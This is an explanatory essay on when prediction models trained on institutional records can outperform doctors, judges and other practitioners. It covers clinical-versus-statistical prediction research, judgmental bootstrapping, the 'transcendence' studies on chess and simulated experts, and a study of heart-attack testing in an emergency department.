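# When models trained on institutional records know more than any practitioner, and how that can be tested

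## What a career can teach and what an institution records

Hospitals record symptoms and diagnoses, courts record charges and bail decisions, tax authorities record returns and audits, and delivery firms record addresses and delivery times. These institutional records, pooled over many employees and years, cover far more cases than one person could handle in a career. Since the 1920s, researchers have used such records to build formulas that predict how a new case will turn out. Machine-learning models make the same kind of prediction using many more variables.

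Practitioners, the people who make these decisions for a living, also learn from cases. Doctors, judges, tax examiners and dispatchers get better with experience, or at least tend to believe they do. Whether a model trained on the records can reach judgments that no practitioner could depends on how much a person can learn from a career of cases and what the records contain beyond that.

### How practitioners acquire judgment

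The psychologist Gary Klein had studied fire commanders whose snap decisions were good, while Daniel Kahneman had spent decades on experiments in which intuition failed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), they nevertheless agreed on two conditions for skilled judgment. The environment must be regular, with stable links between cues a person could notice and what happens next. The person must also have had the chance to learn those links through long practice with quick, unequivocal feedback.

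An experienced nurse on a ward for newborns meets both conditions, because infection has early signs and a blood test soon shows whether the baby is infected. A stock trader doesn't meet the first condition. If public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it, so the trader has little to learn from experience. People can still learn from patterns that are regular but uncertain, as poker players do when practice improves their bets even though they still lose plenty of hands.

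Many professions meet the conditions for only some of their tasks. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and accountants, and poor performance among court judges, psychiatrists, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be reliable on accounts receivable but much weaker at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm, so it makes little sense to ask whether a doctor is an expert without naming the task. The doctor's confidence is a poor guide, because people can't reliably tell a skilled hunch from an unskilled one.

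Some feedback is worse than none. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, retell the story of an early 20th-century New York physician who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before the symptoms were plain. He did it by feeling patients' tongues. His hands carried the infection from one patient to the next, so his diagnoses always proved right and seemed to confirm his method.

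Hogarth had earlier called such environments wicked, and their opposites kind. The 2015 paper sharpens the distinction by separating the setting in which people learn from the setting in which they apply what they have learned. The two settings match in a kind environment, apart from random error, and differ systematically in a wicked one. For example, a personnel manager who hires only applicants scoring above 10 on a test never finds out how the low scorers would have performed. If the firm also gives its new hires excellent mentors, their good results make the test look even better.

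More experience does not fix this. Hogarth and colleagues point out that larger samples might not help when the mismatch is partly systematic, and this applies to databases as well as to memory. A file of 100,000 hires that includes nobody with a score below 10 has the same gap as the manager's memory. Records improve on experience when they include something the practitioner's experience left out, such as a later outcome that another office recorded.

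### Formulas against clinicians

Researchers were comparing practitioners with records long before computers were common. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 parolees from three Illinois prisons. He listed 21 facts about each, such as age, type of offence and previous record, and counted how many were favourable. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) compares this tally with the forecasts of prison psychiatrists. The psychiatrists were slightly better at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left a sizeable share of cases undecided, while the tally covered every parolee.

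In a study published by Sarbin in 1943, counsellors at the University of Minnesota predicted the first-term grades of 162 new students from test scores, a personality inventory, an eight-page form and an interview. A clerk predicted the same grades by putting only two numbers, high-school rank and an aptitude score, into an equation derived from an earlier group of students. The clerk's predictions correlated with the actual grades at 0.45 for men and 0.70 for women, compared with 0.35 and 0.69 for the counsellors' predictions.

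The psychologist Paul Meehl collected these comparisons in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). "Clinical" here means any judgment that a person reaches informally, and "statistical" means a formula or a table. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces the book's conclusion that the formula was about as accurate as the clinician, or more accurate, in all but one of 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly one admits them. Grove and Meehl later reclassified the exception as a tie because its original statistics were inflated. Nearly all the studies concerned reoffending, success in training or recovery from severe mental illness, and Meehl thought a sweeping generalisation premature.

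In 2000, Grove, Zald and colleagues published a larger test, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, which analysed 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Formulas were clearly more accurate in 63 studies and clinicians in 8, while the other 65 were roughly even. "Clearly" meant a gap about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. The formula never had more information than the clinician, and in most studies it had less. The eight studies that favoured clinicians had no obvious field or type of clinician in common, and Grove and Meehl attributed them to chance and the clinicians' extra information.

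The models tied with practitioners in nearly half the studies and did usefully better in nearly all the rest, a milder result than the overwhelming win often described. Strikingly, training, interviews and extra information rarely put the practitioner ahead.

Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that the method of scoring explains much of this. Suppose that a forecast is a probability p, that the event either happens (y = 1) or does not (y = 0), and that the penalty is the squared error (p − y)², averaged over many cases. This is the Brier score, and lower is better. Now take all the patients whose recorded data are identical, and let q be the share of them who have the event. A method that uses only those data must give them all the same p, so its average penalty in that group is

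q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

and this is smallest when p = q. If 15 of 100 such patients return to hospital within a month, the best forecast for each of them is 15%, with an average penalty of 0.1275. A doctor who answers "no" for all of them scores 0.15. The best forecast is a rate, and one learns rates by counting.

The proof holds the data fixed, so it does not settle whether a practitioner can do better than the table. A doctor who notices something that is not in the record can split the 100 patients into finer groups and get below 0.1275. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has broken a leg this week. Anyone who knows about the leg will predict better than the table. Meehl accepted this, but replied that one should count how often clinicians are right when they overrule the table. Sarbin's counsellors had interviewed every student, yet they found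 surprisingly few facts of this kind.

Recht limits the argument to cases where a question has a short list of possible answers, a machine can read the data, and people judge success on average. The argument also requires the future to resemble the past, and formulas become less accurate as the population changes.

### The arithmetic of a career

Even in a kind environment, a practitioner can see too few cases to learn from. A family doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 220 days a year, for 35 years does 20 × 220 × 35 = 154,000 consultations, but many of these are return visits. If they involve 5,000 different people, the doctor can expect to see a condition that affects 1 person in 100,000 only 5,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.05 times. About 19 in 20 such doctors will retire without having seen a case. Records on 300 million people should contain about 3,000 cases. Epic, an American maker of medical-records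 software, puts the number of patients in its pooled hospital data at 304 million (*About Cosmos*).

The advantage matters much less for common conditions. A condition that affects 1 person in 100 gives the same doctor 50 patients, which is a fair number to learn from if the doctor hears how they fared. Specialists also close some of the gap. A referral clinic serving 10 million people could in principle see all 100 who have the rarer condition. And the 3,000 cases are in the records only if someone recognised and recorded them, which is a lot to assume about a disease that most family doctors never see.

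### Three meanings of "better than a lifetime of practice"

Saying that a model "knows more than any practitioner" can mean that it is more accurate than the average practitioner, that it is more accurate than the best one, or that it has learned something no practitioner knows. People easily confuse these claims, which need different evidence.

The studies that Meehl and Grove collected mostly concern the average practitioner. The claim about the average practitioner is the most modest of the claims, and it may matter most to a patient, since few people get to choose the best doctor in the hospital.

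There is less evidence about the best practitioner. Meehl complained that only five of his studies scored the clinicians separately. In one of them, by Melton, 14 counsellors forecast the grades of 543 students. Eleven were less accurate than the equation and three were more accurate, though not significantly. In a Harvard comparison from 1936, one of three members of the dean's office did better than the equation, but the margin was too small to be meaningful in a sample of 100 students. If 14 equally good forecasters are scored on the same cases, one of them will come top by luck. Researchers therefore have to pick the best practitioner on one set of cases and test that person on another. Meehl saw this in 1954 and asked for studies that followed clinicians over time.

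The claim that a model contains knowledge no practitioner has is the hardest to support, and the early studies offer little evidence on it. Kahneman and Klein observe that these studies found no case in which clinicians missed a highly valid cue that the formula used. They would not expect one, because people with enough practice and quick feedback usually find strong, simple cues for themselves. Such knowledge is more likely to involve weak cues that show up only across many cases, settings where feedback is missing or misleading, or conditions too rare for a practitioner to learn about in one career.

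Practitioners sometimes know things that their institution's records don't contain. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests were positive. At first the nurses could not explain how. Interviewers drew out a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses can't record a cue in a chart if they can't name it. A model trained on that unit's charts might therefore find a pattern that none of its nurses knew and still be less accurate overall than an ordinary nurse there.

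### Labels and tests

A model learns from past cases that each come with an answer, called a label. A decision label records what a practitioner decided, such as a judge's refusal of bail. An outcome label records what happened later, such as a defendant on bail missing a court date. A model trained on decision labels learns to predict what judges will decide, while one trained on outcome labels learns to predict what defendants will do. Much of the dispute over what such models can learn depends on which kind of label their makers used.

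Any test of a model needs held-out data, which are cases that the developers use only for testing. Otherwise the model can score well by memorising its examples. A hospital might train a model on admissions up to the end of 2022 and test it on those of 2023. The predictions of Sarbin's clerk were already tested this way, since the equation came from earlier students.

Results are often reported as an AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If a model predicts missed court dates with an AUC of 0.8, and we pair each defendant who missed court with each who appeared, the model gives the higher risk to the one who missed court in 80% of pairs. For suicide risk, *Structured data vs. unstructured data in machine learning prediction models* (2022) cites evidence that clinicians'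 unstructured judgment is no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.5, compared with 0.70 to 0.80 for structured psychometric scales.

The other measure, calibration, is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives 1,000 patients a 20% risk of readmission, about 200 of them should be readmitted. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Halving all of a well-calibrated model's probabilities would not change the ranking, so the AUC would stay the same, but the forecasts would be too low by a factor of two.

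Neither measure shows what would have happened if the practitioner had decided differently. To estimate that, researchers look for a natural experiment, where something close to chance decides how similar cases are treated. For example, patients who arrive at an emergency department at night get whichever doctor is on shift. If one doctor admits many more of them than another, comparing the later health of the two groups gives some idea of what the extra admissions achieved.

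## How a model that copies practitioners can outperform them

A model trained on an institution's records can, under some conditions, outperform every practitioner it copies, even if the records contain only their decisions, such as doctors' prescriptions or judges' rulings. This is possible because practitioners make different mistakes, and the model can learn the answers most of them agree on.

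### Exact copies and majority votes

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, set out the conditions. Each decision earns a reward, which could be as simple as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model "transcends" the k practitioners in its training data if its average reward R on the test cases is higher than the best practitioner's:

R(model) > max[R(1), R(2), …, R(k)]

An exact copy can't do this. Zhang and colleagues assume that each case goes to a practitioner chosen at random and that the model has unlimited data. Ordinary training then brings the model's probabilities into line with the average of the practitioners' own. If 60% of doctors would admit a certain kind of patient, the model gives "admit" a probability of 60%. If it then answers at random according to these probabilities, it will do as well over many cases as a doctor picked at random. Its average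 reward is

R(model) = [R(1) + R(2) + … + R(k)] / k

and an average is never higher than the largest number in it.

The result changes if the model always gives its most probable answer. A setting called temperature controls how often it does so. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always gives the answer with the most support among the practitioners, which is in effect the winner of a vote. Zhang and colleagues prove that lowering the temperature far enough lets the model beat the best practitioner if and only if the answers that win these votes do.

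A model can outperform a practitioner even if it is trained only on that practitioner's records. A doctor might know the right answer but pick at random in 30% of cases because of tiredness or distraction. The right answer would still be the doctor's most common response to each kind of case, so a model that always gave that response would avoid those errors.

A vote can also combine the knowledge of specialists. Suppose that ten doctors each know a different field perfectly and guess evenly among five diagnoses in the other nine. In any field, the right diagnosis gets the specialist's whole vote and a fifth of everyone else's, or 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 28% of the total, against 18% for each wrong one. Each doctor would be right 28% of the time across an even mix of fields, while the vote would always be right. This works only because the non-specialists' guesses are spread out. If all nine made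 the same wrong guess, they would outvote the specialist.

### A test on chess

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess, where skill is easy to measure. They trained three small language models on games from Lichess, a free chess site whose records for January to October 2023 hold about a billion games. The training data for one model used only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. Each model learned only to predict the next character in the written list of moves, without access to the rules, the board or the players' ratings. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish to establish its rating.

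At a temperature near zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform those players. Higher temperatures made the models worse, as the theory predicts. In a shorter account of the work, Zhang and Malach (2024) mention an earlier example, the chess model Maia 1, which learned from players rated 1100 to 1200 but played at about 1500.

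Most of the gain came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. That fits how weak players tend to lose. They play reasonable moves until they blunder, and they blunder in different places, so the majority usually avoids any given blunder.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third model failed because its players were too similar. A player rated 1000 may play like one rated 1500 who often makes mistakes, but a player rated 1500 doesn't play like one rated 2000 who makes mistakes. In common positions, moves varied less in the 1500 data than in the other two sets. But each increase in the rating limit changed both the players' skill and their variety, so the chess results can't show which mattered. A separate simulation gives the explanation some support. Five artificial experts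 classified cases using distorted versions of a correct rule, and a model trained on their answers beat the best of them when the distortions were large and the temperature was low.

### Mistakes that a whole profession shares

How much a majority vote improves on individual practitioners depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose 101 practitioners answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The number who are right on a given case averages 60.6, with a standard deviation of about 4.9. A majority needs 51, roughly two standard deviations below the average, so the majority is right about 98% of the time.

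Now suppose the practitioners all get the same 20% of cases wrong, perhaps because they learned from a textbook that misdescribes one form of a disease. On the remaining 80% they do as well as before. The majority is right in 0.8 × 0.98 ≈ 78% of cases. Adding more practitioners can raise this only to 80%, because they would get the same 20% wrong too.

Errors usually overlap in part. Take judgments that are numbers, such as an insurance premium or the length of a sentence. Let each practitioner's error have variance s², and let any two practitioners' errors have correlation r. The sum of n errors has n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average error:

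s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

With r = 0, the variance is s²/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. With r = 0.3, averaging ten practitioners reduces the variance to 0.37s², a hundred to 0.307s², and a million to 0.30s². Averaging any number of such practitioners is therefore no more accurate than averaging 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent ones.

People who learned from the same textbooks, passed the same examinations and follow the same guidelines probably have a fairly high r. When r is high, averaging the decisions of a few dozen practitioners gives most of the possible improvement, and adding thousands more gives almost nothing. Decisions by people trained differently, perhaps in another country, could help more because their mistakes are less likely to match those of the first group.

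### Learning from whoever knows the field

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can surpass the people it copies. "Skill denoising" removes their scattered mistakes. In "skill selection", the model learns each kind of answer mainly from the people who know the subject. In "skill generalisation", it combines knowledge that no single person has in full.

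Selection can work even for an exact copy, because the proof against exact copies assumed that cases go to practitioners at random. Suppose a heart specialist is right in 90% of heart cases and 50% of skin cases, and a skin specialist is right in 50% of heart cases and 90% of skin cases. With equal numbers of both kinds of case, each would be right 70% of the time. But if the hospital sends each specialist 80% of the cases in their own field and the rest to the other specialist, a model that exactly copies the hospital's records will be right in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82% of cases.

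Abreu and colleagues prove a condition that two practitioners, a and b, must meet if an exact copy is to beat them both. Let r(a) and r(b) be their expected rewards on a given case, and g(a) and g(b) the chances that each of them handled it. Averaged over the test cases,

[r(a) − r(b)] × [g(a) − g(b)]

must be greater than zero. In other words, the one who is better at a case should tend to be the one who handled it. In the hospital example, the product is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for both kinds of case. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. A doctor who is better at everything and also sees most of the patients satisfies it, yet a mixture of that doctor's decisions with a weaker colleague's can't beat the better doctor.

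Institutions that refer cases by specialty therefore produce better records for a model to copy than those that assign them at random. This advantage depends heavily on good referrals, because if difficult cases mostly go to whichever junior practitioner is available, the records will mostly contain junior practitioners' answers to them.

To test the three routes, Abreu and colleagues invented a world of people and places linked by thousands of facts, and simulated experts who each knew some of those facts. They trained language models on what the experts wrote. In the denoising test, each expert knew only 20% of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on the writing of 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0, but did only about as well as a single expert at a temperature of 1.

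People who are usually wrong can produce a model that is usually right when there are many possible wrong answers. About 20 experts in 100 agreed on the correct answer to each question, while the errors of the other 80 were spread over many alternatives, so the correct answer was the most common one. A yes-or-no decision has only one wrong answer, so if most judges get a certain kind of case wrong, the majority answer will be wrong too.

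To test selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 topics and gave each expert only 1% or 10% of the total. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, and it improved as the experts kept more closely to topics they knew.

Generalisation, tested with two-step questions, was harder. For example, one expert might know who founded a company and another where that person was born, and the question would ask for the founder's birthplace. The model answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as naming the most common answer of the right type. Varying the wording of the training texts raised this to 37%. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, it answered more than 60% correctly, but this splits the problem into two questions, each of which some expert could have answered.

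A hospital might have similar gaps. Its kidney doctors might know which drugs build up in a patient with failing kidneys, while its heart doctors know which drugs disturb the heartbeat at high doses. But the simulated experts stated their facts in plain sentences, whereas prescription records contain doctors' choices without the reasons. Combining such choices is probably harder.

### Replacing practitioners with models of themselves

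Psychologists were beating practitioners with copies of their own judgments more than 50 years ago. The method, known as judgmental bootstrapping, fits a formula to one person's past decisions and then uses the formula in place of the person. (Statisticians use "bootstrapping" for something unrelated.)

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) used data that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each psychologist rated how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, based on the patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. Goldberg fitted a linear formula to predict each psychologist's ratings from those scores, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. He then compared the psychologists' ratings and the formulas' predictions with the diagnoses.

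| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Formula based on actual diagnoses | 0.44 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | 0.35 |
| Model of that average | 0.33 |
| Typical model of one psychologist | 0.31 |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |

For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the model was more accurate than the psychologist it copied. When Goldberg fitted each model to a tenth of the patients and tested it on the others, the model was still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

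Goldberg also worked out when a model should win. Let Rs be how closely a linear formula can reproduce the psychologist's ratings, Re how closely the best linear formula can predict the diagnoses, and G the correlation between the predictions of these two formulas. Let C be the correlation between what the formulas leave unexplained in the ratings and in the diagnoses, which reflects any skill that a linear formula misses. The model's advantage is then

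G·Re·(1 − Rs) − C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

The first part is what the model gains by being consistent. Bored or tired people rate the same patient differently on different days, but a formula doesn't. The second part is what the model loses by leaving out the psychologist's subtler judgments. For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Re 0.46, Rs 0.77 and C 0.08, so the model gained about 0.07 from consistency and lost only about 0.05 from the skill it missed.

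Averaging the judgments of all 29 psychologists worked better than modelling one of them. It removed much of the inconsistency, raising Rs from 0.77 to 0.89. But G rose only from 0.68 to 0.72, so the group weighted the questionnaire scores hardly better than its typical member did. Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, whom Goldberg quotes, warned in 1965 that if judges share a misconception about a piece of information, a model of the judges will reproduce it. Shared misconceptions may be why the average did worse than the best psychologist, and why a formula based on the actual diagnoses beat them all.

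Later studies found similar gains, most of them small. Robyn Dawes modelled a graduate admissions committee's decisions on 111 applicants, and the model's correlation with later faculty ratings of the students was 0.06 higher than the committee's. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies, including Dawes's. The model did better than the people in 42 of 52 tasks, with an average gain of 0.07. The gain was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts, which was too small to rule out chance.

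Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of Linear Judgment*, also found that bootstrapping helped less when people had more expertise. After adjusting for task difficulty, they found that experts applied their own rules more consistently than novices but did not have better rules. A model of an expert therefore has less inconsistency to remove. These estimates all concern linear formulas. A modern model could also learn some of the subtler judgments that such a formula misses, but it would still learn the expert's misconceptions.

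### How much practitioners disagree

Averaging removes only the errors that practitioners don't share, so one can estimate its possible benefit from how much they disagree. If two practitioners judge the same case, and their errors have the same mean, the same variance s² and a correlation of r, the expected squared difference between their answers is 2s²(1 − r). Averaging can reduce the error variance by at most half of this, s²(1 − r). The remaining variance, rs², comes from errors they share and doesn't show up as disagreement.

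Practitioners judging the same case often disagree widely. Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019) reproduces Kahneman's description of an experiment at an insurance company, in which about 50 underwriters priced the same realistic cases. For random pairs of underwriters, the researchers divided the difference between the two premiums by their average. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* reports a median result of 55%. A difference of that size means, for example, that one underwriter asks for $7,250 and another asks for $12,750. Claims adjusters who valued identical claims differed by a median of 43%. When the researchers asked 828 senior executives how much variation they expected in expert judgments, the median answer was 10%.

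Criminal judges disagree on a similar scale. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* describes a study in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. A model that learned the average sentence for each kind of case would remove most of this variation between judges. If all the judges were too harsh on one kind of offence, the model would be too harsh on it as well.

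These studies gave several people the same case, while an institution's records usually contain one decision per case. If two doctors treated patients whose records look the same differently, they may have disagreed, or one of them may have noticed something that never entered the record. A model can't distinguish these possibilities, so averaging removes what the doctor noticed along with the inconsistency.

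Random assignment helps to separate the two. TRAC, a research organisation that publishes data on American immigration courts, explains the reasoning in *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*. If a court assigns asylum cases at random and each judge hears enough of them, every judge gets an equivalent mix, so differences in their grant rates must come from something other than the merits of the cases. In San Francisco, TRAC (2025) found that one judge had granted asylum in 97.1% of cases over about six years and another in 4.8%. The most extreme pair in a large court will always differ more than a typical pair, and TRAC counted 50 judges in San Francisco in an earlier comparison, but chance could hardly produce a gap of that size if the judges applied similar standards. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag had already concluded in *Refugee Roulette* that asylum outcomes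 depend largely on which official decides the claim.

Where cases go to judges at random, a model can't rely on the better judge having heard the case, so it can improve on the judges mainly by combining their decisions, as a vote would. The result of that vote depends on who the judges are. US immigration judges granted 38.2% of asylum claims in August 2024 and 19.2% a year later, according to TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025). By June 2026 they were denying 94%, a change that TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) attributes partly to the government's dismissal and appointment of judges. A model trained on the 2026 decisions would probably refuse many applicants whom a model trained on the 2024 decisions would accept. It would be more consistent than the judges, but the decisions couldn't show that it was more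 accurate.

### Is this only averaging?

Denoising looks partly like the old finding that a crowd's average beats its typical member, which makes "transcendence" seem a grand word for it. Engineers have long let several models vote for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues make this connection themselves, and say that their results are no evidence that a model can produce solutions beyond a human expert. The comparison seems incomplete to me because a model also does something that an ordinary vote can't.

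An ordinary panel needs every member to judge every case, which Goldberg called extremely inefficient. Institutional records rarely contain several opinions on one case, so a model must work out which cases are alike and pool the decisions across them. In the chess data, most positions after about move 16 occurred only once, so the models had to draw on what players did in similar positions. Similarly, a patient whom only one doctor has seen could get something close to the majority view of a hundred doctors, if the model is right about which patients are alike.

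Selection also differs from a simple vote, because a few specialists can outweigh a larger group of less knowledgeable colleagues. Generalisation goes furthest beyond averaging, but the evidence for it here comes from an artificial world. The gains there were modest unless the model wrote out its steps. Abreu and colleagues add that their three routes don't cover the discovery of new skills.

Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, distinguishes four standards. A model that imitates people could have a smaller error than the average person, the group's averaged answer, the best person overall, or whoever is best on each question. Cunningham argues that removing noise and combining specialists can be enough to meet the first three. To meet the fourth, the model must combine knowledge in new ways, start from better assumptions about what patterns to expect, or use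 knowledge that people have but can't put into words.

An experienced dispatcher may use unspoken knowledge of this kind to see at once whether a delivery route is workable, without being able to explain why. The dispatcher has no time to look at a million routes, but a model that had learned to predict the dispatcher's verdicts could score them all and pick the best. It would be using the dispatcher's own judgment to find a route the dispatcher would never have thought of, although the top-scoring route might be one the model had misjudged.

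Decision labels alone can't confirm any of these gains. In the example with 101 practitioners who make independent errors, a model that followed the majority would be right about 98% of the time. But it would match a new practitioner's decision only about 60% of the time, because that practitioner would be wrong 40% of the time. Anyone who scored the model against those decisions would count nearly all of its corrections as mistakes.

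## Learning from outcomes that practitioners never see

An emergency doctor who sends a patient home with a diagnosis of acid reflux rarely hears what happened next. If the patient was really having a heart attack, she may have come back during someone else's shift, gone to another hospital or died at home. The hospital can find out by linking the record of her visit to its later records and to death certificates. The linked records supply outcome labels, which let a model learn things it couldn't learn from doctors' decisions. For example, outcome labels can reveal a mistake that every doctor makes, because the patients still fall ill even when the doctors all agree.

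A model trained on outcome labels isn't necessarily right when it disagrees with a doctor, because a patient's later health depends partly on her treatment, and the doctor may have noticed something important that never entered the record. Two studies of heart disease, by overlapping teams, dealt with these problems in some detail.

### Who gets tested for a heart attack

In the first of these studies, a heart attack means a new blockage in the arteries that supply the heart muscle. The definitive test is catheterisation, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries, injects dye and looks for the blockage on an X-ray. The cardiologist can open the artery during the same procedure with a stent, a small metal tube. Catheterisation costs nearly $30,000 and can cause a stroke or kidney failure. A stress test, which monitors the heart while the patient exercises, costs about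 $4,000 but can't confirm or treat a blockage. Doctors therefore can't test everyone who arrives with nausea or a tight chest.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied 246,265 emergency visits to a highly ranked American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors ordered one of the two tests after 2.9% of visits. The model's task was to predict which tests would find a blockage, using 16,405 variables that were available when the patient arrived. These included the patient's age, main symptom, and diagnoses and laboratory results from the previous two years. Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained the model on about three-quarters of the patients and kept the rest, with 61,965 visits, as held-out data. (The paper's introduction gives the training share as two thirds.)

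The model's label was whether a tested patient received a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. Mullainathan and Obermeyer assumed that cardiologists treat the blockages they find, so the label partly depends on cardiologists' decisions. If cardiologists treat too readily, the tests will look more useful than they are. The study would then undercount unnecessary tests, so overtreatment can't explain why it found so many.

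Testing cost an average of $89,714 for each year of life it saved, which American health economists would usually consider good value, but the cost varied widely with patients' predicted risk. In the fifth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, 1.1% of tests led to treatment, and testing cost about $1.35 million per life-year. In the highest-risk fifth, 42.9% of tests led to treatment, and testing cost $46,017 per life-year. Overall, 62% of tests cost more than $150,000 per life-year, a common limit for what is worth paying.

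This evidence of over-testing is fairly direct, because the hospital knew the result of each test. Under-testing is harder to establish. Doctors had tested only 38.3% of patients whose predicted risk was as high as the top fifth's, but nobody knew what tests on the others would have found.

### Mistakes or private information

Taken at face value, the model's predictions implied that testing high-risk patients in the held-out data would have found 2,738 blockages in addition to the 266 that doctors found. That would mean doctors missed about nine blockages in ten, which is hard to believe because studies from before these tests became widespread found that emergency departments missed between 2% and 11%.

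Suppose 100 patients have identical records, but 20 of them look grey and sweaty. The doctor tests those 20 and finds blockages in 8, while 2 of the other 80 also have one. A model trained on the tested patients estimates a 40% risk for everyone with this record, including the 80 untested patients, whose real risk is 2.5%. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because the training data include test results only for patients whom a doctor chose to test.

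Mullainathan and Obermeyer could measure part of the effect using electrocardiograms (ECGs), which trace the heart's electrical activity. The doctors had seen these traces, but the main model did not use them because only 29.4% of patients had one. In their *Appendix to: Diagnosing Physician Error* (2021), they report that among patients with the same predicted risk, those with a warning sign called ST elevation were 7.2 percentage points more likely to be tested, and their tests were 24.7 points more likely to lead to treatment, so the doctors were evidently responding to a real signal.

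They then trained a neural network on the ECG traces together with the original model's predictions. Adding the traces lowered the predicted risk for more than 97% of the patients who had an ECG. It lowered the predicted risk for all of the highest-risk untested patients, and about a quarter of them dropped out of the highest-risk group. The original model had overestimated their risk because it lacked information that the doctors had, and doctors can also see things that an ECG doesn't record.

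To find out whether doctors had still made mistakes, Mullainathan and Obermeyer counted late-diagnosed heart attacks, dangerous heart rhythms and deaths among the untested patients over the next 30 days. They counted a late diagnosis only if a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, confirmed it, so a billing code alone was not enough. If doctors had left high-risk patients untested for good reasons, few of those patients should have come to harm.

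Among all eligible untested patients, 1.1% had one of these events, below the 2% at which widely used guidelines recommend considering a test. Mullainathan and Obermeyer then divided patients into ten risk groups, with cut-offs chosen so that each group had the same number of tested patients. The highest-risk group contained only 0.15% of untested patients, but 15.6% of those patients had an event. The next group contained 0.75% of untested patients, and 6.8% of those had one. These figures may be too low because the hospital would not have recorded heart attacks treated elsewhere, though it did learn of deaths elsewhere through Social Security data.

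An emergency doctor who sees 3,000 patients a year would see about four untested patients from the top risk group, and on average fewer than one of those four would have an event within 30 days. Even a doctor who learned the outcome of every case would need years to notice that these patients had anything in common.

The doctors might have recognised the danger but considered these patients too frail for an invasive procedure. But Mullainathan and Obermeyer had already excluded people aged 80 or over and those with conditions such as dementia or advanced cancer. The untested patients whom the model flagged were 58.5 years old on average, close to the tested patients' 57.8. Patients with recorded reasons to avoid treatment were older, averaging 68.5.

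Doctors give an ECG to anyone they suspect of having a heart attack, including people too frail for surgery, because the result affects which drugs and monitoring they need. Yet some high-risk patients had no ECG, and 4.3% of them had an event within 30 days, compared with 7.5% of all untested patients at that level of risk. The lower rate suggests that doctors did have useful private information, but it is still more than double the guideline's threshold.

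### Why fees can't explain both errors

Hospitals earn money from tests, so one might suspect that doctors judge the risk correctly and simply test too much. Mullainathan and Obermeyer use a small model of the decision to show why this can't be the whole explanation. Let b be the patient's true chance of a blockage, given everything the doctor can see. Let q be the chance that a test detects a blockage that is present, and p the chance that it reports one that isn't. A test costs T, a stent costs S, and V is the value to health of opening a blocked artery. Testing is worthwhile if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

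bqV > T + S[bq + (1 − b)p]

The expression in square brackets is the chance of a positive result, true or false. A fee for each test in effect lowers T for the doctor. That can lead the doctor to test people who don't need it, but not to skip people who do. If doctors do both, some of them must have the wrong value of b.

### Comparing shifts

Later events show that the untested patients were in danger, but not that a test would have helped them. To find out whether testing helps, Mullainathan and Obermeyer used a natural experiment. A team made up mostly of nurses is the first to assess patients who reach the emergency department. A nurse who notices that a man with chest pain is sweating may tell the doctor, or may assume the weather is the cause. Some teams' patients therefore get more tests than others', and patients don't choose which team is on duty.

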